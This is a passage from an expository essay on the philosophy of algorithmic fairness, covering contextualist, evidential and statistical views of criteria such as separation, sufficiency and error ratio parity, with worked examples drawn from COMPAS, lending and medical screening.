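| Would stay without the money | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, get the money | 120 | 160 |
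| Share of recipients who would leave | 71% | 48% |
| Share of non-recipients who would leave | 17% | 7% |

White pupils need the money less often than black pupils, both among those who receive it and among those who miss out, which can look like favouritism towards white pupils. Loi and colleagues reply that violating either separation or sufficiency will seem wrong to some extent, and that their principle gives a reason for accepting this violation. A child who needs the money has a 75% chance of getting it in either group.

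The city could misjudge the programme if it looks only at who actually left school. Suppose the money works, and all 450 recipients who would have left now stay. The city would then count them as false positives and find false positive rates of 47% for black pupils and 33% for white pupils, although the programme satisfies separation exactly. The city could avoid this by testing the model on earlier pupils, who were never offered money. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can change the outcomes they predict, but set the problem aside.

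Swapping D and Y gives sufficiency in the same way, since what happens to people is now the advantage and the decision justifies differences in it. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs take part in Formula 1 races. It watches each client drive alone for ten hours and recommends racing only to those who are likely enough to avoid a fatal crash. Survival is the only advantage that counts. Following T. M. Scanlon's view of warnings, they suppose that clients who race on the company's recommendation have a claim to survive that clients who ignore a warning lack. Men and women who get the same recommendation should then be equally likely to survive.

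They say they chose this moral theory to fit the criterion, and it ignores the enjoyment of racing and injuries short of death. They also mention insurance, which is a more natural case. People who pay the same premium should on average get the same amount back. If men and women both pay £600 a year, but men's claims average £500 and women's £350, the women can complain that they are paying too much for what they get.

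In both cases it makes some sense for the decision to justify the outcome, because the decision is a warning people can heed or a price they pay. Detention before trial is different because release is itself the advantage, and a judge's decision to detain someone can't justify detaining them. If the justification is that the defendant would otherwise commit a crime, the principle requires separation, and so supports ProPublica's side of the COMPAS dispute.

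Independence follows if everyone has the same claim. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equation but allows J to be dropped, which leaves E(U | A = 1) = E(U | A = 0). If the advantage is the decision itself, each group must receive positive decisions at the same rate. An example would be a city offering free swimming lessons to which every child has an equal claim.

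Independence also follows if people's claims differ but each group has the same mix of strong and weak claims. People with equally strong claims are selected at the same rate whatever their group, so the groups' overall rates are equal too. For hiring, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish a person's potential at birth, their ability when they apply, and the CV and interview from which the employer judges that ability. Suppose two groups are equally able but CVs understate the ability of one. If ability justifies a job offer, a fair employer will hire from both at the same rate. If instead the groups had equal potential but one went to worse schools, equal hiring rates follow only if potential, not present ability, justifies an offer.

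Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the origin of the differences between groups doesn't by itself settle whether fairness requires independence. They give two counterexamples to the rule they consider most natural, which is that fairness requires independence exactly when the differences come from unjust social conditions or faulty measurement.

### The answer to the impossibility results

An example that Loi and colleagues adapt from Long shows how to use the principle to choose between conflicting criteria. A teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, giving an A to 3 of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims and a B to everyone else. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct, so the grades satisfy sufficiency. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists whose papers deserve an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims. If the grade is the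 advantage and the quality of the paper is what justifies it, the principle requires separation, so the grading is unfair even though the predictive values are equal.

Separation and sufficiency thus reverse the roles of the decision and the outcome, so that one is the advantage and the other is what justifies it. Within one setting, the decision can't play both roles, so the principle never requires both criteria for the same advantage. The theorems show that an imperfect system can't meet both when base rates differ, but this doesn't make the system unfair. Someone who objects that white recipients of the school money need it less often than black ones is using a criterion that applies in another kind of setting.

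The criteria can still conflict when one system has two purposes. Suppose a bank rates each loan applicant as safe or unsafe, lends accordingly, and also tells applicants their ratings to help them judge whether they can afford a loan. The principle might require separation for the lending decision and sufficiency for the advice, as it did for the racing drivers. If the groups default at different rates and the ratings are imperfect, the ratings can't satisfy both criteria. A contextualist would have to say that one purpose matters more for fairness, or that no such rating is fair.

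How much people benefit often depends on the combination of decision and outcome. A loan helps a borrower who repays it but may ruin one who defaults. Baumann and colleagues therefore assign a value to each combination. Suppose a repaid loan counts as 1, a default as −1 and a refusal as 0. A bank lends to 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 45 borrowers repay in one group but only 35 in the other. The bank satisfies independence, but the average benefit is (45 − 5)/100 = 0.4 in the first group and (35 − 15)/100 = 0.2 in the second. If all applicants have an equal claim to benefit, the bank violates the principle.

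Loi and colleagues accept that separation and sufficiency are each necessary only in very special cases, and say that learning this would be a moral insight. That is reasonable, but it makes their view less useful as a defence of the criteria, because an auditor who has only a table of errors can't tell whether the setting is one of the special cases.

### One kind of fairness or several

Other contextualists do not base the criteria on a single principle. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, hold that the correct ideal of equality itself varies with context. They think basic moral principles and the facts of a setting together determine which ideal applies, and that ideal justifies using a particular criterion.

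One of Castro and colleagues' ideals is formal equality of opportunity, under which anyone may apply for a position and the best-qualified applicant gets it. Substantive equality of opportunity adds that everyone must have had enough of a chance to become qualified. Suppose a graduate programme requires a difficult test, and minority applicants do badly because they can't afford to prepare for it. The programme may satisfy the formal ideal, but Castro and colleagues consider it unfair. A third ideal, luck egalitarianism, holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own.

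Fleisher objects that this kind of pluralism seems ad hoc. When simple statistical criteria turned out to conflict and to have counterexamples, contextualists responded by positing a kind of fairness for each criterion to express, which is a large claim about morality to adopt just to keep some formulas. Fleisher suspects that "fair" has one ordinary sense, which philosophers have been trying to capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports this, since it treats algorithmic fairness as ordinary fairness applied to algorithms. But it adds that fairness is contested and that people in this debate use the word for several moral ideas.

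The complaint doesn't fit Castro and colleagues very well. Philosophers argued about equality of opportunity and luck long before anyone audited COMPAS, and Castro and colleagues use these ideals mainly to find fault with the criteria. In one case, an employer uses a very accurate but imperfect test. Members of an oppressed minority are more likely to be qualified, because other employers discriminate against them and leave good candidates without jobs. Castro and colleagues hold that this test violates equalized odds while treating everyone according to merit. None of the criteria they examine matches any of their ideals in every case, which suggests that they aren't trying to rescue the criteria.

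Loi and colleagues have an even more direct reply, as Fleisher acknowledges. They have only one principle of fairness, and only the advantage and its justification vary. It is not ad hoc to say that need justifies medical treatment and that the quality of a paper justifies its grade. Their formula comes from work on equality of opportunity by the economists Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, who applied it to incomes in France in 2009, so it was not invented to deal with algorithms either.

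Fleisher's complaint is stronger against the derivation of sufficiency, because the moral theory that makes the decision its own kind of justification does look tailored to the result, at least in the racing example. Loi and colleagues believe better examples exist, but concede that perhaps no correct theory of justice makes sufficiency necessary in real circumstances. If so, we could still use their principle to determine when separation matters, but it would no longer imply that each side of the COMPAS dispute is right in some setting.

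### Criteria as reasons that others can outweigh

Fleisher thinks a more serious problem for contextualism is that a fair system can fail a criterion even in the setting that was supposed to make that criterion necessary. One could respond with a weaker claim, which Fleisher calls the contributory view, that violating a relevant criterion always makes a system unfair to some extent but other considerations can outweigh this. The setting still determines which criteria are relevant. Two conflicting criteria can both be relevant, and then an imperfect system will be unfair in some respect whatever its designers do, though it may still be fair on balance.

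The intuition behind fair equality of chances seems to support this weaker view at least as well as the stronger one. When Loi and colleagues compare the conviction rates of innocent black and white men, they call the gap unfair "at least pro tanto", meaning that it counts towards the procedure being unfair. It doesn't follow that every procedure with such a gap is unfair overall, as it would be if equal rates were a necessary condition for fairness.

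Hedden's verdict that the coin algorithm is perfectly fair, not just fair on balance, counts against this view. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life does the right thing but may still owe an apology, whereas nobody owes the people in room B anything for the extra mistakes made about them.

A defender could answer that unequal error rates contribute to unfairness only between socially salient groups. The coin example doesn't refute that, because the rooms are not such groups. But the defender then has to explain why the same gap in error rates is unfair between races but not between rooms. The explanation will probably mention how society treats the races, which makes it unclear how much of the unfairness comes from the gap itself.

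This is close to Fleisher's own objection. The criteria describe how results are distributed, and very different processes can lead to the same distribution. Suppose that two cities give the school money to 75% of the white children who need it and 60% of the black children who need it. In one city, officials threw away applications from black neighbourhoods. In the other, a flood destroyed a random batch of applications, and more of them happened to come from black families. Only the first city discriminated. Fleisher thinks that a biased system is wrong for reasons to do with discrimination, equal respect and democratic legitimacy, and that frequencies matter only as an indication of these.

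The objection is persuasive about discrimination, but it assumes that an unequal distribution can't be unfair in itself. An egalitarian may say that needy black children in the second city also got less than their fair share, though nobody is to blame, and that the city should make it up to them. On this view, the 75% and 60% measure how often people in each group got what they had a claim to. This reply works only where the decision is itself the advantage and the recorded outcome is what justifies receiving it. It gives little support to a statistic such as the share of COMPAS's high ratings that turn out to be correct, which doesn't by itself measure what anyone gained or lost.

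Fleisher's alternative, the evidence account, treats a violation as a sign of unfairness, not as part of what makes a system unfair. If we learn that a gap has an innocent cause, then on the evidence account it may no longer be evidence of unfairness, whereas on the contributory view some unfairness remains as long as the criterion is relevant.

However, the difference between the contributory view and the evidence account may disappear on one theory of what reasons are. The philosophers Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star argue that a fact is a reason to do something if and only if it is evidence that one ought to do it. The contributory view implies that violating a relevant criterion is a reason, based on fairness, against using a system. On Kearns and Star's theory, the violation is therefore evidence that one ought not to use the system. If the violation bears on what one ought to do only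 by bearing on whether the system is unfair, it must be evidence of unfairness, as the evidence account holds. The same steps work in reverse, so Fleisher regards the two views as essentially identical on this theory.

Many philosophers reject Kearns and Star's theory because they think a reason to do something should explain why one ought to do it. A botanist's warning that a mushroom is poisonous is evidence that one ought not to eat it, but the poison explains why. Fleisher's objection to the contributory view likewise assumes that reasons explain, and that a gap in error rates is more like the warning than the poison. If reasons must explain, Fleisher argues, frequencies are poor candidates for reasons. If they need not, that favours Kearns and Star's theory, which makes the contributory view the same as the evidence account. The egalitarian can reply that reasons must explain, and that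 unequal prospects for equally deserving people do explain why a system is unfair.

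## The view that the criteria are evidence

Hellman proposed a version of this view before Fleisher named it. Her criterion in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, error ratio parity, requires a system's ratio of false positives to false negatives to be the same for each legally protected group it scores. She treats a difference in this ratio as grounds for suspecting unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

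COMPAS is far from meeting the criterion. In ProPublica's Broward County data, it made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. Most of its errors were therefore false positives for black defendants and false negatives for white defendants. Hellman sometimes defines the ratio using error rates instead of numbers of errors, which widens the gap to 1.6 and 0.49.

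### What the error ratio expresses

The two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful. If airport security searches a harmless passenger, the passenger loses some time and privacy, but if it misses a terrorist, people may die. Security staff therefore search people on very slight suspicion. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence to convict. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer, a principle now known as the Blackstone ratio.

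The costs of the errors determine how sure one should be before acting. Let a be the cost of convicting an innocent person, b the cost of acquitting a guilty one, and p the probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)·a < p·b, which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b)

On the Blackstone ratio, convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a jury should be at least 10/11, or 91%, sure before it convicts. In a civil case the two errors are about equally bad, so anything over 50% is enough. Hellman gives the example of a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John if he is on trial for assault, but find against him if Bill is suing him for damages.

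If the law let juries convict black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, it would clearly discriminate by race. Hellman argues that such a standard can be stated as either a level of confidence or a ratio between errors. A system with many false positives per false negative for one race and few for the other therefore appears to hold the two races to different standards, which she compares to treating "blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

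She then explains why the appearance can mislead. Suppose a judge considers both errors equally bad and detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. She sees 100 defendants from each of two groups, and her risk estimates are accurate:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 70% risk (detained) | 60 | 20 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk (released) | 40 | 80 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
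| False positives | 18 | 6 |
| False negatives | 8 | 16 |
| False positives per false negative | 2.25 | 0.375 |

The judge applies one rule to everybody, but the error ratio is six times as high in group 1. More of its members are above the threshold, where every mistake is a false positive, and fewer are below it, where every mistake is a false negative. Hellman gives the example of a police force that arrests the first hundred people it meets on the street. The pattern of errors at their trials should be quite different from the pattern at the trials of people the police had good reason to arrest, even if the courts use the same standard of proof for both.

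### Why a disparity calls for a look at the data

Unequal base rates can explain unequal error ratios, but the base rates may be wrong or unjust. Hellman thinks unequal error ratios give people a moral reason to investigate both possibilities.

Base rates can be wrong because researchers usually have records of arrests, not crimes. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state defended the law by noting that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted this evidence because the police might be arresting reckless young men but driving reckless young women home. If police likewise arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, arrest records will exaggerate any difference in how often the two groups reoffend.

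Decisions based on accurate base rates can still add to the harm of a past injustice, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. For example, suppose that people who left school early are more likely to reoffend, and that many black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A tool that uses education to predict reoffending then makes the bad schools a reason for keeping them in jail. Similarly, a parole board might find that prisoners who were abused as children reoffend more often. If the board keeps them in prison longer for that reason, it makes them worse off because someone wronged them, even if its predictions are correct.

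An auditor who knows that the base rates differ could examine the data without calculating the error ratio. Hellman answers that the ratio shows how the difference in base rates affects people, and so raises the stakes of getting the data right. That is a good reason to spend money on better data, but it isn't evidence that the data are flawed. Similarly, engineers inspect a dam above a town more often than one above empty fields because a failure would do more harm, although the town doesn't make a crack any more likely.

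Hellman also treats unequal error ratios as evidence that something is likely to be amiss, but only for groups that have suffered mistreatment. If a medical test has different error ratios for two randomly chosen groups because one happens to be sicker, there is little reason to suspect biased records or past injustice. There is good reason to suspect both when the groups are black and white Americans. Much of the suspicion therefore comes from what people already know about the groups.

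### Belief and action

Hellman thinks the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were comparing measures of different things. COMPAS's developer emphasized predictive parity, which concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, while ProPublica emphasized error rates, which concern what to do. Questions of fairness are usually about how to treat people, so she considers predictive parity poorly suited to measuring fairness.

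She illustrates the gap between belief and action with a woman called Leslie, who has a baby daughter and finds a live bat in the house. The doctor believes that the baby is healthy and thinks it very unlikely that the bat bit her or had rabies, but still recommends treatment, because rabies is fatal unless treatment begins soon after exposure.

Another of Hellman's examples is an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether this is unfair to men seems to depend on whether the errors raise or lower their grades. If the errors give some unprepared men good grades, a well-prepared man can complain that his grade doesn't set him apart from them. But if people reading the grades don't know who is a man, a well-prepared woman with the same grade has the same complaint. Hellman concludes that the complaint is about inaccurate exams, not about how the exam treats men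 compared with women. She concedes that a lack of predictive parity could sometimes be a form of unfairness.

But the division between belief and action is too simple. In the formula for when to convict, p is what the jury believes, and a and b are how bad the mistakes are; the formula doesn't include the false positive rate. A judge deciding whether to detain someone needs to know how likely people with that person's score are to reoffend. Predictive values measure this likelihood, and it is why Hedden wanted scores to be calibrated.

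The rabies case shows that the severity of a mistake matters when deciding how to act, but severity is not the same as frequency. An error ratio would connect the two if it revealed how heavily a decision-maker weighs each mistake, but Hellman's point about base rates shows that it doesn't do this reliably. Error rates are therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust or adopt a tool than for deciding what to do with a particular defendant.

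### Evidence of unequal concern

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people from one group relative to people from another, not on the outcomes each group gets. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of resentment as a response to a lack of goodwill, and on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination by employers. A decision-maker's attitudes to mistakes determine how sure they need to be before they act, so unequal concern leads to different thresholds for different groups.

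Suppose a judge thinks that wrongly detaining a black defendant is as bad as wrongly releasing one, but that wrongly detaining a white defendant is three times as bad as wrongly releasing one. By the formula above, she will detain black defendants when their risk exceeds 50% and white defendants when it exceeds 75%. If a black defendant and a white defendant both have a 60% risk, she will detain the black defendant and release the white one because of their race. If fairness depends on how much concern she has for each defendant's interests, she is unfair even in a year when no defendant's risk falls between 50% and 75%.

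Outsiders can't observe how much a judge cares, and often can't observe her thresholds either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Babic and Johnson King instead use the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference in that ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Prima facie evidence looks like evidence at first, but may turn out not to be once more is known.

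That caution is necessary because the judge in the table above had one threshold and two very different error ratios. A judge can also have equal error ratios while caring less about one group. Suppose a third group of 100 contains 20 people with a 70% risk, 20 with a 40% risk, 40 with a 20% risk and 20 with no risk. If the judge cares less about this group and detains its members whenever their risk exceeds 30%, she makes 18 false positives and 8 false negatives. She makes the same number of each error for group 1, whose members she detains only when their risk exceeds 50%.

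Thresholds are also imperfect evidence of concern. Setting bail too high may hurt a poor defendant more than a rich one, who can pay it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Long the view that fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group, and so using different thresholds when that harm differs. A judge may therefore care about everyone equally and use two thresholds because her mistakes hurt some people more than others.

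### Fleisher's account

Fleisher, in a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, extends the idea to all the group criteria. On the evidence account, violating a genuine fairness criterion "(potentially) provides defeasible evidence" that a system is unfair, and satisfying one potentially provides defeasible evidence that it is fair. The evidence is only potential because the same result may be evidence in one setting and irrelevant in another. It is defeasible because further information can cancel or outweigh it.

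Other philosophers had said in passing that violating one of these criteria might be weak evidence of unfairness. Fleisher points out that they usually said this about the criteria they rejected, while treating another, such as calibration by group, as a real condition for fairness. He treats none of the criteria as a condition. He also denies that the evidence has to be weak, since in the right circumstances a violation may strongly support the conclusion that a system is biased.

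The account relies on three assumptions, which Fleisher takes to be common ground among theories of evidence:

1. What counts as evidence, and how strong it is, depends on what the people assessing it already know.
2. Later information can undermine or override a piece of evidence.
3. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on how probable that fact would be if the hypothesis were true.

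The third assumption needs a comparison to be useful. In the stabbing case, if everyone in the house had used the knife that day, a suspect's fingerprints on it would be equally probable whether or not the suspect was guilty, so they would not be evidence of guilt. Similarly, unequal false positive rates are evidence of unfairness only if unfair systems are more likely to have them than fair ones in the setting being considered.

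These assumptions lead to a procedure for using the criteria. An evaluator first works out which moral principles apply to the decision and what is known about its social and causal background. The evaluator then asks what results a fair or unfair system would produce against that background, and compares the answer with the system's actual results.

A mismatch doesn't automatically count against the system, because the expectation depended on a description of the setting as well as on moral principles. Suppose an auditor expects a fair loan-scoring tool to have the same default rate at each score for two groups, but finds different rates. The tool may be biased, or a factory that employed mostly people from one group may have closed during the year the data covers, without the auditor knowing. Fleisher accepts that a surprising result can show either that people have misunderstood the setting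 or that the system isn't respecting the relevant moral reasons.

The procedure also explains how different criteria can matter in different settings even if there is only one kind of fairness. Suppose fairness is always equality of opportunity. For people deciding whether to borrow money, equal opportunity may require equally good information, so one would check calibration. For defendants awaiting trial, it may require that harmless people of each race run the same risk of detention, so one would check false positive rates. Contextualists such as Loi and colleagues choose criteria in much the same way, but they treat the chosen criterion as a requirement, whereas Fleisher treats it as a test that a fair system might occasionally fail.

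Fleisher says little about what makes a criterion "genuine", which is a weakness. With enough background knowledge, almost any statistic could be evidence of unfairness. Processing times would be evidence, for example, if a lender's tool took longer to process applications from one neighbourhood and the auditor knew that officials flagged those applications for extra checks. Presumably the genuine criteria are those that help in many realistic settings. But then they differ from other statistics in how useful they are, and the evidence account gives little reason to consider false positive rates more closely tied to fairness than processing times.

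### The credit-score example

Fleisher illustrates the procedure with a credit score designed to help consumers judge whether they could pay back a loan. Because the score's purpose is to inform people, a fair one should be equally informative for black and white users, so one would expect it to be calibrated by group. If it isn't, some users are getting a misleading picture of their finances because of their group, and the violation is evidence of unfairness.

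Suppose the score has only two levels and is calibrated. In both groups, 40% of people with a "risky" rating would default on a loan, as would 10% of people with a "safe" rating. The groups have different default rates, and everybody involved knows this. The numbers for 1,000 users from each group might be:

| | Black users | White users |
|---|---|---|
| Rated risky | 500 | 200 |
| Rated safe | 500 | 800 |
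| Would default | 250 | 160 |
| Would repay | 750 | 840 |
| Would repay but rated risky | 300 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |

The impossibility results show that, with these base rates, a calibrated score like this one must have unequal false positive rates. A fair score would therefore show the same disparity. Fleisher concludes that the disparity isn't evidence of unfairness here, although someone who saw only the last row might well suspect that the score is biased.

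If r is the share of a group rated "risky", calibration means that the group's default rate is 0.4r + 0.1(1 − r). A default rate of 25% gives r = 0.5, and one of 16% gives r = 0.2. Anyone who knows the default rates and knows that the score is calibrated can therefore calculate the false positive rates in the last row without looking at any errors. Given both facts, the disparity is certain whether the score is fair or unfair, so it can't help anyone decide which it is. Scores with many levels don't allow this calculation. For those scores, known base rates make a disparity less surprising but may not explain all of it.

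Philosophers call information of this kind an undercutting defeater. It stops a piece of evidence from supporting a conclusion, without being evidence for the opposite conclusion. Learning the users' default rates removes one reason for thinking the credit score unfair, but it doesn't show that the score is fair.

A rebutting defeater outweighs the evidence without breaking its connection to the conclusion. In Fleisher's everyday example, Lisa's coat on the rack is some evidence that she is in the office. If a trustworthy colleague says she is out today, one should believe the colleague, though the coat is still evidence. For the credit score, suppose that a check of 200 users finds the ratings too pessimistic about black users, and a later check of 50,000 finds them calibrated. The small check was carried out properly and gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the larger one is much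 better evidence.

The distinction between undercutting and rebutting matters because a rebutted disparity still counts slightly against the system, while an undercut one doesn't count at all. Fleisher isn't consistent about which occurs when an institution deliberately favours a disadvantaged group. In one of his cases, a university's score is not calibrated by race because its designers wanted to benefit black applicants. He says that learning this removes any support the violation gave to a charge of unfairness, which is undercutting. In another, a school directs more of its cash assistance to black pupils to redress past wrongs, and he says this rebuts the evidence from unequal false positive rates. Undercutting seems the better description of both, since the policy explains why a fair programme would have the disparity. Both cases also assume that affirmative action is fair. Someone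 who thinks it unfair would take the same discovery as confirming the suspicion of unfairness, so people with different moral views can disagree about whether a piece of information is a defeater.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. The default rates in the example undercut the evidence from false positives only if they are accurate. Even accurate rates may have an unjust cause. Hellman cites press coverage of a Berkeley study that found that black and Latino home buyers paid higher interest than white and Asian ones. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay. If black users default more often because lenders overcharge them, the unequal false positive rates still don't show that the score misinforms anyone, but the difference in default rates points to unfairness elsewhere.

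### How conflicting criteria can all be evidence

The evidence account is compatible with the impossibility results, because pieces of evidence can conflict. A jury can learn something from two honest witnesses even if they contradict each other.

In the credit score example, knowing that the score is calibrated and that base rates differ can make unequal false positive rates irrelevant. In other cases, evidence from one criterion may outweigh evidence from another. Fleisher thinks this happens with COMPAS, where unequal false positive rates override the evidence of fairness from calibration because they concern who is needlessly imprisoned. That is a reason to care more about false positives, but it doesn't show that their rates are strong evidence about fairness.

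Third, Fleisher suggests that conflict between the criteria can itself be informative. The criteria conflict only when base rates differ, and in some settings, such as criminal justice, that difference is evidence of injustice. However, the auditor usually knows the base rates already, because calculating the error rates requires the same records. The conflict then only draws attention to a difference that was visible in the data.

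The impossibility results show that when base rates differ, every imperfect system fails separation or sufficiency, so learning that a system has failed at least one of them is no evidence that it is unfair. An auditor has to know which criterion the system failed, by how much, and whether a fair system in that setting would have failed it too.

### What the criteria are evidence of

According to Fleisher, Hellman takes calibration to be evidence about whether a person has the predicted trait, and error rates to be evidence about what people ought to do, whereas on the evidence account both are evidence about whether a system is fair. This contrast understates how close the two views are, because Hellman also says that unequal error ratios suggest unfairness. The views differ more clearly on calibration, which Hellman thinks relates to fairness only indirectly.

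Babic and Johnson King disagree more with Hellman and Fleisher than those two do with each other. Suppose a conscientious judge applies one threshold to everyone, using risk scores based on arrest records that exaggerate how often black people reoffend. Many more harmless black defendants than harmless white ones are jailed as a result. For Babic and Johnson King, fairness is equal concern, so the judge has not been unfair unless she would have checked the records more carefully had the errors mostly hurt white people. For Hellman, the errors are a reason to investigate the records and to hesitate before using the scores. For Fleisher, they can be evidence that the whole arrangement is unfair, including the policing that produced the records, whatever the judge's attitudes.

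Some defenders of calibration would describe this case differently. Long and Eva accept that unequal false positive rates can indicate past injustice in the society around an algorithm, but distinguish this from bias in the algorithm itself. Fleisher rejects the distinction as a way of deciding which criteria matter, because he thinks an algorithm's fairness always depends on the social system in which people use it. He allows others to keep the distinction for different purposes, and it is useful to developers. A developer can correct a faulty formula but can't change how the police patrol a city, so it helps to know which problem a disparity indicates.

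Two related proposals treat the criteria as tools for finding unfairness. Fleisher notes that Clinton Castro, whom he otherwise reads as a contextualist, briefly suggests using them as rules of thumb for detecting it. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach treat the criteria as measurements of something that nobody can observe directly. Social scientists check whether such measurements are reliable (repeating them gives similar results) and valid (they capture what they are supposed to capture). Hellman cites an example from Jacobs and Wallach's work, in which an employer uses previous salary as a measure of an applicant's quality. Salary may be a reliable measure, but it reflects past discrimination by race and sex, so using it would repeat that discrimination.

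Fleisher considers this approach complementary to the evidence account, since measurements are one kind of evidence. But a measurement is supposed to show how much of something there is, and evidence need not. If the false positive gap measured unfairness, doubling the gap would normally mean more unfairness. On the evidence account, a larger gap may only be stronger evidence that a system is unfair, and in the credit-score example it may not even be that. Validity is also hard to test. One can check a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature everyone agrees on, but people seldom agree on which real systems are fair.

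## The view that the criteria say little about fairness

The criteria may be, at best, weak evidence of unfairness. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that gaps in error rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group and are a poor guide to how a decision-maker treats people.

They think a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. A judge with a double standard would depart from this rule among people close to the threshold, detaining one defendant and releasing another who is just as risky. But error rates also count everyone far from the threshold, whom she would treat the same way under either standard. This problem is called infra-marginality, and Ian Ayres in 2002 and Camelia Simoiu and colleagues in 2017 had already discussed how it affects tests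 of discrimination by human decision-makers.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Suppose a judge knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending and detains those whose risk is above 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a risk of 0.6 (detained) | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants with a risk of 0.2 (released) | 50 | 80 |
| Detained, would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
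| Released, would reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Released, would not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 16/28 = 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

The false positive rate is three times as high in group A, although the judge uses the same threshold for both groups. As with Hellman's error ratio, the difference arises because more of group A is above the threshold. The figures are also very weak evidence of where the threshold is. If the judge had secretly used 0.25 for group A and 0.55 for group B, she would have detained the same people, and the table would be identical.

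A group's false positive rate can also fall when its situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly by black people, and that the new defendants pose little risk of violence. Suppose this adds 40 people to group A, none of whom would reoffend, and the judge releases them all. The group's false positive rate drops from 33% (20/60) to 20% (20/100). The extra arrests alone shrink the gap between the groups by more than half.

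A tool can have a higher false positive rate for one group without having worse information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this on the Broward County data by estimating each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence. Their estimates ranked black defendants about as accurately as white ones, yet the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants at a threshold of 25%. They then deliberately made the estimates for black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in a pool its average. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for black defendants were barely better than random guesses, so that those above the threshold were there mostly by chance rather than because they were the riskiest.

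A court could instead equalise the rates by using two thresholds, about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but it also says that white defendants face the stricter rule, which is true only in this order.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. If 25% is the right threshold, this is too harsh on white defendants. It may also harm black communities, if the victims of released black defendants mostly live near them.

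The longer journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) adds a medical example in which patients and doctors want the same thing. A blood test for diabetes is worthwhile only for people whose risk is high enough, and the example sets that threshold at 1.5%. In a survey of about 15,000 American adults, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans were above the threshold. Among people without diabetes, the figures were 79% and 67%, so screening everyone above the threshold gives unequal false positive rates. Doctors could screen 75% of each group with thresholds of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. But they would then miss some Asian patients who should have the test and give it to some white patients who would be better off without it.

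The journal version also proves that such cases are normal. For almost every set of risk distributions, the threshold rule that does people the most good violates both independence and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that exceptions exist but are as rare as a dart landing on one exact point of the board. Because the theorem is about exact equality, it makes some gap nearly inevitable, but a gap of 22 percentage points, as between groups A and B, still needs an explanation.

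The 2018 paper recommends that developers apply a single threshold and use race or sex in the risk estimates where that makes them more accurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show why with the diabetes data. If the model leaves out race, a nominal threshold of 1.5% becomes an actual threshold of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Both versions of the paper allow exceptions to the single threshold, for instance where a college values a diverse student body. The journal version puts more weight on consequences and recommends that developers spell out a policy's competing goals and choose between them openly. In its model of college admissions, imposing several popular criteria produces a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could have chosen directly.

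Corbett-Davies and Goel call the criteria ill-suited "either as diagnostics or as design constraints", but their argument is compatible with the criteria being some evidence of fairness. They say that a group's higher false positive rate may be due to a lower threshold or a higher base rate, and that it is hard to tell which. A fact with two possible explanations can still be evidence for either of them, though usually not strong evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel also assume that fairness is mainly a matter of using one threshold on accurate estimates. Loi and colleagues, who think equally deserving people should have equal prospects whatever their group, could accept every number in the table and still object to the 33% and 11%.

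### Combining two unreliable tests

The best reply to the statistical argument is Gaebler and Goel's *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), which examines two common tests. The benchmark test, like independence, compares how often members of each group get a certain decision. The outcome test, like predictive parity, compares how often those decisions turn out to be right. Infra-marginality can make either test misleading, but Gaebler and Goel prove that, under one assumption, at least one of them must be correct, so if both give the same result, that result is correct.

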